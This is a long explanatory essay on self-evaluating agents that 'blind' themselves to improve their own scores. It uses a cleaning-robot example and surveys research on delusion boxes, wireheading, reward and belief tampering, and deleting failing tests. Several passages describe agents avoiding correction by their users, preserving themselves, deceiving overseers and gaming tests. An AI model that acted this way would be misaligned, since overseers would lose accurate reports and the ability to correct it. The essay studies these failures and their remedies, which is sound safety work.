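# Whether an agent can be kept from blinding itself to pass its own tests, and what integrity of self-evaluation would require

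## An agent that grades itself, and what it means for it to blind itself

Self-evaluation is a judgment that an agent makes about its own action, plan, output or character, and then uses to decide what it does, keeps or reports. A person who rereads a letter before posting it does this, and so does a program that tests the code it has just written. The judgment is useful only if it depends on how good the work is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of that dependence failing, which later work has often reused. In it, a hypothetical office-cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any messes, so it can earn the reward either by cleaning or by closing its eyes and leaving the office dirty.

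An agent blinds itself when it removes, avoids or distorts information that its own evaluation would use, so that the evaluation comes out better. Closing its eyes is one example.

### The parts of a self-evaluating agent

A few terms describe the robot and also apply to most agents that grade themselves. The state is the actual condition of the office. An action is something the robot does, such as mopping or shutting its eyes. An observation is what the robot receives through its sensors. The robot uses its observations so far to form a belief, which is an estimate of the state that can include things out of view. The evaluator is the part of the agent, or the separate system, that turns information into a score or verdict.

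Suppose the office contains three messes, two in the open and one behind a desk. The state is three messes, and the observation is a camera image that shows two. Based on the image and what it has learned about offices, the robot believes there is a one-half chance of another mess behind the desk, so it expects 2.5 messes on average. The evaluator subtracts one point per mess, so the score is −2 if it uses the image and −2.5 if it uses the robot's belief. The score would be −3 if it knew the true state.

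An evaluator that works from the image gives an observation-based score, which depends on what the agent perceives, while one that works from the belief gives a state-based score, which depends on the state of the world as best the agent can infer it. Designers would generally like to score the state itself, but no sensor captures all of it. Amodei and colleagues note that designers can in principle always write a reward over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true goal. The dependencies in such a reward are often long and complicated, so designers settle for something simpler, like the number of messes in view. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) distinguish the intended reward R\*(s), which depends on the true state s, from the implemented reward R̃(o), which depends only on the observation o and is the one the agent receives.

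A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a number, called a reward, and it acts to make its expected total reward as large as it can. Expected utility is a more general notion. It is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s), where the sum runs over the possible resulting states s and U(s) is the value of each.

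Software agents built on language models already have this structure. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a model splits a task into subtasks and hands each one to a fresh copy of itself. Before the copy starts, the parent writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to one. Another call to the same model then marks the copy's work. The score is zero if the copy did not complete the subtask, and otherwise it is the weighted sum of the marks for each criterion, which range from 0 to 1. The same model therefore divides up the problem, does the work and grades it. To reduce the risk this creates, Lyu and colleagues freeze each rubric before the work begins, so that the criteria cannot be adjusted to fit the result. They also do not train the writing of rubrics on the reward for the task itself, because the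 writer and the solver could then adapt to each other in ways that raise scores without improving the work.

### Four ways to a good score

The robot's best possible score is 0. There are four possible ways to reach it, and which of them work depends on whether the evaluator reads the image or the belief.

| Route | What the robot does | Messes left | Observation-based score | State-based score |
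|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | Clears all three messes and looks again | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alter the sensor | Shuts its eyes | 3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Alter the evaluator | Rewrites the rule so that every input earns 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alter the belief | Overwrites its stored estimate with "no mess" | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Altering the sensor is the plainest form of self-blinding, but the robot can blind itself without damaging anything. Amodei and colleagues also picture it covering messes with material it cannot see through, or leaving its camera working but hiding when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes. The most extreme version is the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them.

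It is hard to say exactly what is wrong with these actions. Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects observations only by changing the state. Once the resulting state s′ is known, the action a gives no further information about the observation: O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′). Mopping meets this definition, but shutting the eyes does not, because the same three messes now produce a different image. Turning to face the next desk fails for the same reason, though nobody would object to it. Counting the direction of the robot's head as part of the state would let turning pass, but the position of its eyelids would then count too, and shutting them would also pass.

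*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) avoids the difficulty by considering a narrower relation, between the observation and the features of the state that matter for the task, which for the robot are the messes. This relation may vary within an intended range, as it does when one turns one's head. An agent tampers when it pushes the relation outside that range. Putting a picture in front of the lens does so, even though the camera still faithfully shows whatever is in front of it. Someone must still specify the intended range, which is easy for a camera and much harder for an agent that chooses which files to read.

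Altering the evaluator is different from self-blinding. A robot that rewrites its scoring rule still sees the messes but no longer counts them. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat tampering with a reward function and tampering with its input as two problems. The distinction is harder to draw when an evaluator consists of many separate checks, as when an agent grades its own code by running tests. Lowering the pass mark spoils the grade but leaves the failures there for the agent to read. Deleting a failing test also spoils the grade, but it counts as self-blinding because the evaluation never receives the failure.

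*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes how an agent could tamper with its own beliefs to earn more reward. It starts with a cleaning robot whose reward depends on what it believes about the room. If the robot updates its beliefs sensibly, it gains nothing by closing its eyes, because darkness isn't evidence that the room is clean. But its beliefs are stored in memory, and a robot that can inspect and edit that memory could write in whichever belief earns the most reward. Or it could replace the routine that forms its beliefs, so that every later observation counts as evidence of a clean room. Majha and colleagues find that an agent can likewise falsify an observation or the process that produces observations, and a reward or the rule that assigns rewards.

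Both edits to belief count as self-blinding, because the belief is the information that a state-based evaluation uses. They also come closest to self-deception, which is forming or keeping a false belief because holding it is advantageous, not because the evidence supports it.

Two wider terms, gaming and wireheading, also apply here. Gaming means raising the score on a test without improving what the test is supposed to measure. Every route in the table except cleaning is gaming, and so are many acts that hide nothing. In another case from Amodei and colleagues, the robot's reward rises with the amount of bleach it uses, so it may pour bleach down the drain. Wireheading is gaming by taking control of the channel that measures or delivers the reward. The word goes back to experiments published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in their brains could stimulate their own pleasure centres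 by pressing a button. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats kept pressing it until they forgot to eat and sleep.

Definitions of "wireheading" vary widely. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, limits the word to direct tampering with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm, and uses separate names for tampering with the reward function and with its inputs. Majha and colleagues apply it to any corruption of an agent's internal parts that earns reward without achieving the designer's goal. The broader sense suits agents that grade themselves, because they may measure their results through a camera, a file of test results or their own written verdict.

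Wireheading and self-blinding overlap, but an agent can do either without the other. A robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing a mess does both. If it writes a high number directly into its reward register, it is wireheading but can still see. If it never opens a cupboard where it suspects there is a mess, it is blinding itself, but it isn't wireheading because it hasn't taken control of anything.

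The labels can also depend on how the designer phrased the goal. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) discusses an agent that should keep a diamond safe in a vault. If the designer specified a reward for the appearance of a diamond, an agent that fakes the appearance has exploited a badly written goal. If the specified reward was for the diamond actually being there, the same fake counts as tampering with the inputs to the reward. The diamond is gone in both cases. Whether the agent also blinded itself depends on whether its own evaluation stopped tracking the diamond too.

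### What resembles self-blinding

An act is self-blinding only if it removes or distorts information, this impairs the agent's own evaluation, and the agent does it to get a better score. Most things that look similar fail one of these conditions.

A robot with dust on its lens may mistake a coffee stain for part of the carpet's pattern and score itself too high, but this is plain error rather than self-blinding, because the dust did not get there for the sake of the score. Biased grading need not be self-blinding either. Engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have written that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human observer would find it obviously mediocre. An agent that sees all of a mediocre page layout and calls it polished may have poor standards.

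Lying to others leaves the agent's own evaluation intact. A robot that has recorded the mess behind the desk but tells the office manager the room is clean still has the record and can act on it.

A code-writing model might also game a test that someone else runs, for example by tampering with its trainers' tests so that they pass. Roger and colleagues hope to catch such tampering by using the model's own knowledge of it, which requires the model to still have that knowledge. After self-blinding, it may not. If the agent and its trainers rely on the same tests, a single deletion both deceives the trainers and blinds the agent.

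Ordinary inattention is the hardest to separate from self-blinding, because every agent with limited time leaves most things unexamined. A robot that mops the hallway and never looks into the kitchen may just be busy. It is blinding itself if it would have looked had looking only been able to raise its score.

An agent can blind itself in this sense without a deliberate plan. A robot may have learned to keep its eyes shut because doing so brought reward during training, even if it has no representation of the score. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal doesn't require a plan either. The agent only has to be able to cause an event that in turn increases its reward. Roger and colleagues, by contrast, count something as measurement tampering only if the AI does it purposefully. For self-blinding, the weaker condition seems better, because an evaluation that has lost its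 information is just as misleading whether or not anyone intended it.

An evaluator may also be blind by design. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) considers agents that work unsupervised for long stretches and need something to judge when they have finished. The judge is often another model that reads only what the agent has put into the conversation. If the agent writes that a website's traffic has improved, the judge can assess that sentence but cannot look up the traffic. Although the agent has removed nothing in this case, the arrangement makes self-blinding easy, because the agent can keep a fact from the judge by leaving it out of the conversation.

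"Self-blinding" also has a benign sense. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, use it for hiding facts that ought not to affect a decision, such as a job applicant's race or gender. To make its judgment fairer, a model can send the question without those details to a fresh copy of itself. Harmful self-blinding makes a judgment more flattering by removing facts that ought to count.

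Letting an agent grade itself therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a designer can choose what the evaluator scores, or how the agent compares its plans, so that the agent has no reason to blind itself even if it can. The second, if the motive remains, is whether anyone can prevent the agent from blinding itself, or at least detect it, when the agent may have removed the evidence that would reveal it.

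## Why an agent scored on its own observations would choose blindness

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine four kinds of agent that can plan perfectly. They argue that three of these would manipulate their own observations, as the robot does when it shuts its eyes, and that two of those three would cut themselves off from the world in the process.

### The delusion box

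In their model, an agent sends an action a, its environment returns an observation o, and the record of the exchange is the history h. The agent is a variation on AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for working out what ideal planning would lead to. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia-style entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

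Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment is the actual world, such as the office. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and applies a function d that turns each observation oᵉ from the inner environment into the observation o that the agent receives: o = d(oᵉ). The agent writes the program for d as part of its action, a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩, where aᵉ is the part that acts on the inner environment. In a single step, the robot can push its mop and send the box a program that rewrites the camera's next observation. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

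The agent chooses the action with the highest value v, which it works out from two equations:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + max v(ha)

The first averages over the observations that might follow action a, using ρ, the agent's own probabilities. The second adds the utility of the history so far, u(h), to the value of the best next action. The weight w sets how much each future step counts. The utility u is an observation-based score because its only input is a history.

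### What each agent does with the box

The four agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it seeks | u(h) | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | The latest reward r, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | To reach a goal once, and soon | 1 when the observations first meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Each step of delay halves the value |
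| Prediction-seeking | To guess its next observation | 1 if the guess is right, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many possible worlds as it can | −ρ(h) | Only the step m steps ahead |

The reward-seeker's observations have two parts, a reward and other information about the world. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it should do so depends on the probability P it assigns to the box existing. Let r now stand for the average reward it expects per step without the box.

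If it uses the box, it gets 1 in every world that has one. Its expected reward is therefore at least P, even if it gets nothing in worlds without a box. If it does not use the box, it gets r in worlds that have one and at most 1 in worlds that don't, so it can expect at most P·r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better once

P > P·r + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At P = 0.8, the robot can expect at least 0.8 with the box and at most 0.68 without it. For a robot that already earns 0.9 by honest work, the threshold is about 0.91.

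These figures are upper limits because both bounds are biased against using the box. Ring and Orseau claim that the agent starts using it no later than these figures indicate. Suppose the robot loses nothing by sending a program to a box that isn't there, and so still earns 0.6. Then it expects P + 0.6(1 − P) from trying, which is more than 0.6 for any P above zero.

The goal-seeker's goal is a condition on what it observes, so to fake success it has to make the box produce a sequence of observations that meets the condition, rather than overwrite a reward number. Suppose the robot's goal is to see a clean office, which takes ten steps of real work or three steps of invented images. Each step of delay halves the value, so if P is the chance that the box exists, faking is worth at least P · 2⁻³ and working is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The robot will fake once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.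 The longer the real work takes, the smaller P needs to be for the robot to fake.

The prediction-seeker uses the box because observations it writes itself are easy to predict. Each wrong guess rules out at least half the weight of the worlds it still considers possible, so an agent makes about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it has learned a world q. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1/2 split equally among 16 worlds that have a box, so each gets 1/32. Learning exactly which world it is in would take about five mistakes, but learning that there is a box would take only about one. It will therefore discover the box long before it understands the office, and after that, real observations only give it more chances to guess wrong.

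Ring and Orseau distinguish between overwriting the reward and replacing the observations, a difference that the word "delusion" tends to hide. The reward-seeker overwrites only its reward, like the robot that writes a high number into its reward register. It still receives the rest of each observation and can reason about it as well as before. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, so they blind themselves to the world.

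The knowledge-seeker gains little from the box. Its utility is higher when ρ(h), the total weight of the worlds consistent with its history, is lower. In the example with 16 worlds, every world would return the same observations if the agent wrote them itself, so the remaining weight could not fall below 1/2 however long it used the box. The agent could instead look at the office, which would rule out every world but the true one and bring the weight down to 1/32. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that an agent cannot introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce.

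Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently, so it could still try the box out. They argue this for an agent that already knows which world it is in, and say they expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

### When the agent can be destroyed

So far, using the box has carried no risk for the agent, because nothing can harm it. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's program inside the inner environment, where events can overwrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

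They then consider a special case in which the only thing that can happen to the reward-seeker's code is that it turns into a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and makes the box output zero. Information about the true reward can still reach the agent through the unaltered part of the observation. With the box set to 1, the reward-seeker gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives. Its utility function then matches the survival agent's, so the same plan is best for both.

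This gives the agent a reason to keep observing the world, since it cannot avoid threats it does not see. But it needs the truth about dangers to its code, and it no longer cares about the quality of its work. A robot in this position would want to know whether the office manager was coming to reprogram it. It would care about the mess behind the desk only if the mess might bring the manager, and it could well falsely tell the manager that the office was clean. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the mere possibility of tampering with its reward later would give a future AI a strong goal of self-preservation and incentives to deceive, and that it might do its assigned work in the meantime only to avoid suspicion.

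The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker are worse off, because they cannot use the box and watch for danger at the same time. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. It might instead pursue its goal in the real world, unless that looked more dangerous. The prediction-seeker has to make mistakes to learn anything that would keep it alive, so Ring and Orseau think it may find the box quite appealing anyway. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, which makes it more timid, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

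Even the survival agent cannot be relied on to keep exploring. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the agent's code for one step and then restoring it. After enough of these experiences, the agent never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

The result also depends on the range of the rewards. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that, for an agent like AIXI, one way of defining death is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of zero. That is the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but the best if they are all negative. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to the suicidal behaviour of agents with negative rewards.

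### How much the argument proves

Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments about the box are not complete proofs, though they are written formally. The inequalities above are sound, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent will have explored enough to become nearly certain that the box exists.

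An agent might never find a delusion box if its initial beliefs keep it from exploring. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes one that starts out almost convinced that the squares next to it are traps. It stays in its corner for the whole simulation, because it loses 1 point for each step it waits and would lose 5 in a trap. An agent with beliefs like these wouldn't get much work done either.

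Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) have since proved a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They consider agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states, such as a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. They prove that there are sets of environments in which an agent that maximises observed reward gets, in the long run, 1 − 1/|S| less true reward per step than the best possible policy, where |S| is the number of states. With ten states and rewards from 0 to 1, the loss is 0.9 per step. An agent that aims for the true reward, and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it, can do equally badly if it has no way to learn which states are corrupt. The theorem concerns worst cases, so it does not show that a typical agent in a typical environment would do this badly. Africa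 and Ting give conditions under which the same incentive arises for language models that grade themselves.

Researchers can use small simulations to watch what agents do when they have something like a delusion box. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built one in which an agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. They ask how the agent could tell the bucket from a sprinkler. It can't if it judges only by how the tomatoes look, because they look watered either way.

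Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of this garden to four language models. GPT-5-mini earned an average observed reward of 13.26, but only 3.41 on the hidden measure of real performance. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. We would expect a gap like GPT-5-mini's if it was using the bucket. But the prompts did not mention the goal or how rewards worked, so the model may have had little idea what the bucket did. An ideal reward-seeker would also use the bucket all the time, and GPT-5-mini was far from doing so, since an observed reward of about 55 was possible.

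Two further idealisations are that using the box carries no penalty and that the agent plans perfectly. A large enough penalty can remove the motive to use the box. If the robot knows the box exists and can earn 0.6 a step by working, it will leave the box alone when each use carries a penalty of more than 0.4. Imperfect planning is harder to allow for, because a real learner can wrongly take a shortcut that an ideal agent would handle sensibly.

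*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a clear case of this. Its agents had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also had artificial needs that grew over time, and earned extra reward for relieving them. One action reset the needs to zero. Relief could earn at most 0.75 per episode, however the agent obtained it, while finishing the task earned a separate reward of up to 1. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, an agent could press the reset once or twice, finish the task and collect at least 1.46 in total, so an ideal agent would do both.

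Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs when the reset was available and in 71 of 80 when it wasn't. With the reset available, their behaviour stayed close to random, so this was more a failure to learn than a clever exploit. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, they learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20. Ring and Orseau's analysis therefore doesn't set a limit on the problem. Some agents will miss a box that an ideal agent would use, and others will fail at their task because of a box that an ideal agent would use briefly and leave.

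### Whether knowledge-seeking is a usable goal

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. In the 2013 interview, Orseau acknowledged that their version works only in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which Orseau said one could well call self-delusion.

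The simulations in *AIXIjs* reproduce the problem. When a tile that emits random observations sits beside the starting point, agents that seek unpredictable observations watch it and stop exploring. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out a related gap in the original argument. The knowledge-seeker has reason to prefer the real world if the box cannot generate random observations. If it can, the agent could get unpredictable observations from the box instead, as it would from a detuned television.

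Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, fixed this by making the agent seek information gain instead, which is the expected change in its beliefs about which world it is in. Static is unpredictable, but once the agent has identified it as static, watching more of it doesn't change those beliefs. They show that the agent does not treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never leave. In the *AIXIjs* simulation, it ignored the noisy tile and explored normally.

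The repaired agent still does no work for anyone. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* presents the agent's not needing a teacher to define its tasks as an advantage, but someone who wants a clean office has a task in mind. Neither −ρ(h) nor information gain favours a clean floor over a dirty one, and a robot with either goal might spill coffee to see where the coffee ran. In some *AIXIjs* runs, the information-gain agent had nothing to learn except the location of a reward dispenser. Once it had found the dispenser, no action had any value to it, and it wandered at random.

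The knowledge-seeker has no reason to blind itself, even though it too calculates its utility from its history of observations. An agent has a reason to blind itself when it can produce high-scoring observations for itself. It can do this with a reward, the sight of a finished job or an easy prediction, but not with a discovery. Most goals that people want to give a machine can be faked in this way. Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work with these goals, so he proposed that an agent compute its utility from a model of the environment that it infers from its observations and actions.

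## Whether judging plans by present values and beliefs removes the motive

Hibbard's proposal belongs to a wider argument that a well-built agent has no motive to blind itself, even if it can. The argument makes three claims about such an agent:

1. It scores a possible future by the state it expects the world to be in, not by what it expects to perceive.
2. It predicts that state with the model of the world it has now, and scores it with the utility function it has now.
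3. Its model predicts that blinding itself would leave the world no better.

If all three hold, blinding gains the agent nothing.

The cleaning robot sees two messes and estimates that the room has 2.5. If it shut its eyes, an observation-based evaluator would score the dark image at 0. But the robot knows that shutting its eyes wouldn't remove any messes, so it still predicts 2.5 and scores the plan at −2.5, the same as standing still with its eyes open. Mopping scores better than either plan, and the robot has to see to mop well.

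The word "now" matters when the robot can edit itself. In the earlier table of routes to a good score, the robot would record a state-based score of 0 after rewriting the scoring rule or overwriting its stored belief. While it is still choosing, it can instead use its present rule to score the room that its present model predicts.

| Plan | Best score the robot could later record | Score its present rule gives to the room it now predicts |
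|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0 | 0 |
| Shut its eyes | 0, if the evaluator reads the image | −2.5 |
| Rewrite the scoring rule | 0 | −2.5 |
| Overwrite its belief | 0, if the evaluator reads the belief | −2.5 |

Only cleaning scores well in the right-hand column. But blindness doesn't lower the score in itself. A robot that has finished for the day and expects no new messes would get the same score with its eyes open or shut, so the argument gives it no reason to keep looking.

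### Scoring a model instead of an image

Hibbard splits the calculation of utility into two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. The model is the program q that best explains the history:

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce this history, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then computes utility from the model's internal states:

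u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The sum runs over the possible histories z of those internal states. For the robot, one history might contain two messes and another three, and the formula weights each history's utility by its probability.

Both kinds of score therefore start from the same data, since the robot knows the office only through its history. Under an observation-based score, the robot treats the latest image as if it were the room, whereas under a state-based score it uses the image as evidence about the room. To interpret that evidence, the robot must take its own actions into account, since a dark image could mean that the lights have failed or that the robot has just shut its eyes. Hibbard points out that if actions had no role in the utility calculation, the agent could not allow for its own inability to observe.

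One of his two worked examples shows what the agent loses by using a delusion box. The environment contains a variable that is either true or false, and the agent observes it directly unless it uses the box. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess on the previous step matches the variable, and 0 otherwise. If it observes the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and must guess at random on the fourth, so it averages (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses the box to write its own observations, it never learns the variable's value and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to use the box. If the score instead compared its guess with its *observation*, the agent would use the box, because it could write in whatever it had guessed and score 1 every time.

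The agent keeps observing because the variable changes unpredictably. Hibbard concedes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would place no extra value on further observations. Like the robot at the end of its day, it would have no reason to keep observing, even though it would not be tempted to blind itself.

Hibbard also acknowledges that he has shown this only by example and has not proved it for a broad class of agents. A more practical difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer therefore has to describe the things that matter, in words, pictures or measurements, and leave the agent to match the description to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write such a utility function.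 Hibbard thinks the approach should still work for agents in the physical world, because their designers know a good deal about it.

A wrong match may be worse than none. If the robot matches "mess" to a dark patch in its camera image, the score again depends on what the robot observes, and the designer doesn't know it.

### Present values and future ones

Some researchers have examined more exactly the claim that an agent should use its present utility function. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this argument and looked for situations in which it fails. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess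 through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step. One is an action in the world, and the other is the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways of working out the value Q of such a choice:

Hedonistic: Q = E[ u_next(h) + γ · V(h, π) ]

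Ignorant: Q = E[ u_now(h) + γ · V(h, π) ]

Realistic: Q = E[ u_now(h) + γ · V(h, π_next) ]

E is the average over the observations that might follow. V is the value of everything after the present step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions; π is the agent's present policy, and π_next is the one it will follow after the change.

The hedonistic agent judges each future with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function but correctly predicts that a changed agent will behave differently.

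Suppose the robot earns 0.6 a step by cleaning and γ is 0.9, so a steady 0.6 is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 in total. It considers switching to a utility function that always returns 1. After the switch it would have no reason to clean, and it would earn only 0.1 a step by its present utility function.

| Agent | Value of staying as it is | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
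| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic robot expects a score of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant robot sees no difference, so it might switch by accident. The realistic robot counts 0.6 for the present step and 0.1 for every later one, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and stays as it is.

Everitt and colleagues prove that each pattern holds generally. A hedonistic agent acts optimally by always choosing the constant utility function. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself unintentionally. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by the original standard, at least in the situations that actually arise.

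Hibbard had already proved that an agent will never change itself if it does so only for a strict improvement. His proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, there would have to be some next observation after which that policy did strictly better than the present one. But the present policy already picks the best combination of action and successor after every observation, so no such policy can exist.

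The result depends largely on the condition about strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues note that it also holds for an ignorant agent, which leaves itself unchanged only because it breaks ties in favour of doing nothing. They dropped the condition and showed that all of a realistic agent's optimal policies make only harmless changes, whereas Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no changes.

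Neither proof covers self-blinding itself. The chess agent might leave its utility function alone and alter the chessboard program to report a win, and Everitt and colleagues say their theorem does not rule this out. The theorem protects the scoring rule but not the information the rule uses. A realistic agent with an observation-based utility function would therefore keep that function intact and use a delusion box to satisfy it. To remove the motives for both changing the function and faking its inputs, a designer needs to make the agent judge plans by its present values and score states rather than observations.

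The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change it, and how. A robot that doesn't know it has a memory chip might spill water on the chip while mopping. Even a well-informed realistic agent sometimes has a reason to stop learning. Exploring usually lowers expected utility by the agent's present beliefs, so an agent whose designers have made it explore may change itself into one that doesn't. It would then know less about its own mistakes, even though it wasn't trying to flatter itself.

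### Following the arrows from action to reward

In their later work on reward tampering, from 2019, Everitt and colleagues present the argument using causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, while arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. Such a path makes the motive possible, but the diagram alone doesn't show whether the agent has it.

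The diagram for the robot starts with a square for its action. The path the designer intended runs from the action to the state of the office, then to the camera image, and then to the reward. A second path runs from the action to the robot's eyelids and then to the image, where it joins the first. The robot can therefore raise its reward by changing the office or by changing how the office appears.

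Now suppose the reward depends directly on the office. The eyelids still affect the image, but the image now affects the reward only by informing what the robot does next. Everitt and colleagues use the general rule that if every path from an observation to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. The robot might therefore clean its lens, but it has no reason to cover it.

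No designer can attach a reward to the office itself, so the nearest practical substitute is a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as input. Everitt and colleagues call this a belief-based reward and trace the idea to Hibbard. The beliefs come from a predictive model, which the agent might alter. To prevent this, the agent evaluates every plan with its present model, just as a realistic agent uses its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues show that one version of this agent has no motive to influence its future models, provided that the model can affect the world only through the agent's actions.

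They think this design solves the problem of tampered inputs only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may learn to enter belief states that the reward function misreads. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. A belief summarizes what the agent has done and seen, so if nothing in the robot's history shows whether there is a mess behind the desk, no belief-based reward can depend on whether there is one.

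A designer could also keep a reward function based on the history but have it take account of the agent's actions, so that it can penalize a robot for shutting its eyes. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. However, the function in their proof rewards only that way of acting, and a designer who knew what it was could program the agent to act that way directly.

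#### A motive to avoid correction

Judging by present values can also give an agent a new reason to avoid information. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. The agent can also reach the tiles that set the reward and change them itself.

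An agent that judges by its present reward function leaves those tiles alone. But if it also foresees that a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks, it walks around the user to avoid being corrected. Similarly, if such a robot did not count coffee stains as messes, it would have a reason to avoid the manager who might tell it that they are. This resembles self-blinding, because the robot avoids a correction that its later evaluations would use, but it does so to protect its present goal rather than to get a better score.

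Designers can remove this motive by having the agent plan as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions, even though that is false. Such an agent neither avoids its user nor tampers with the tiles. But it also doesn't protect its reward function from accidents, and it may leave itself unable to achieve the goal it receives next.

### When the values come from signals

In the examples so far, a designer wrote down the utility function over states. Hibbard's robot gets a description of a mess, and the chess agent in the 2016 paper starts with the utility function its designers gave it. Few people can write down what they want from a general assistant, so developers often train systems on rewards or ratings and hope the systems learn what these were meant to measure.

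Daniel Dewey proposed a way to do this in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. As Hibbard summarises it, the agent holds a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what it has observed. It can then score a future by averaging over the pool:

Score = Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

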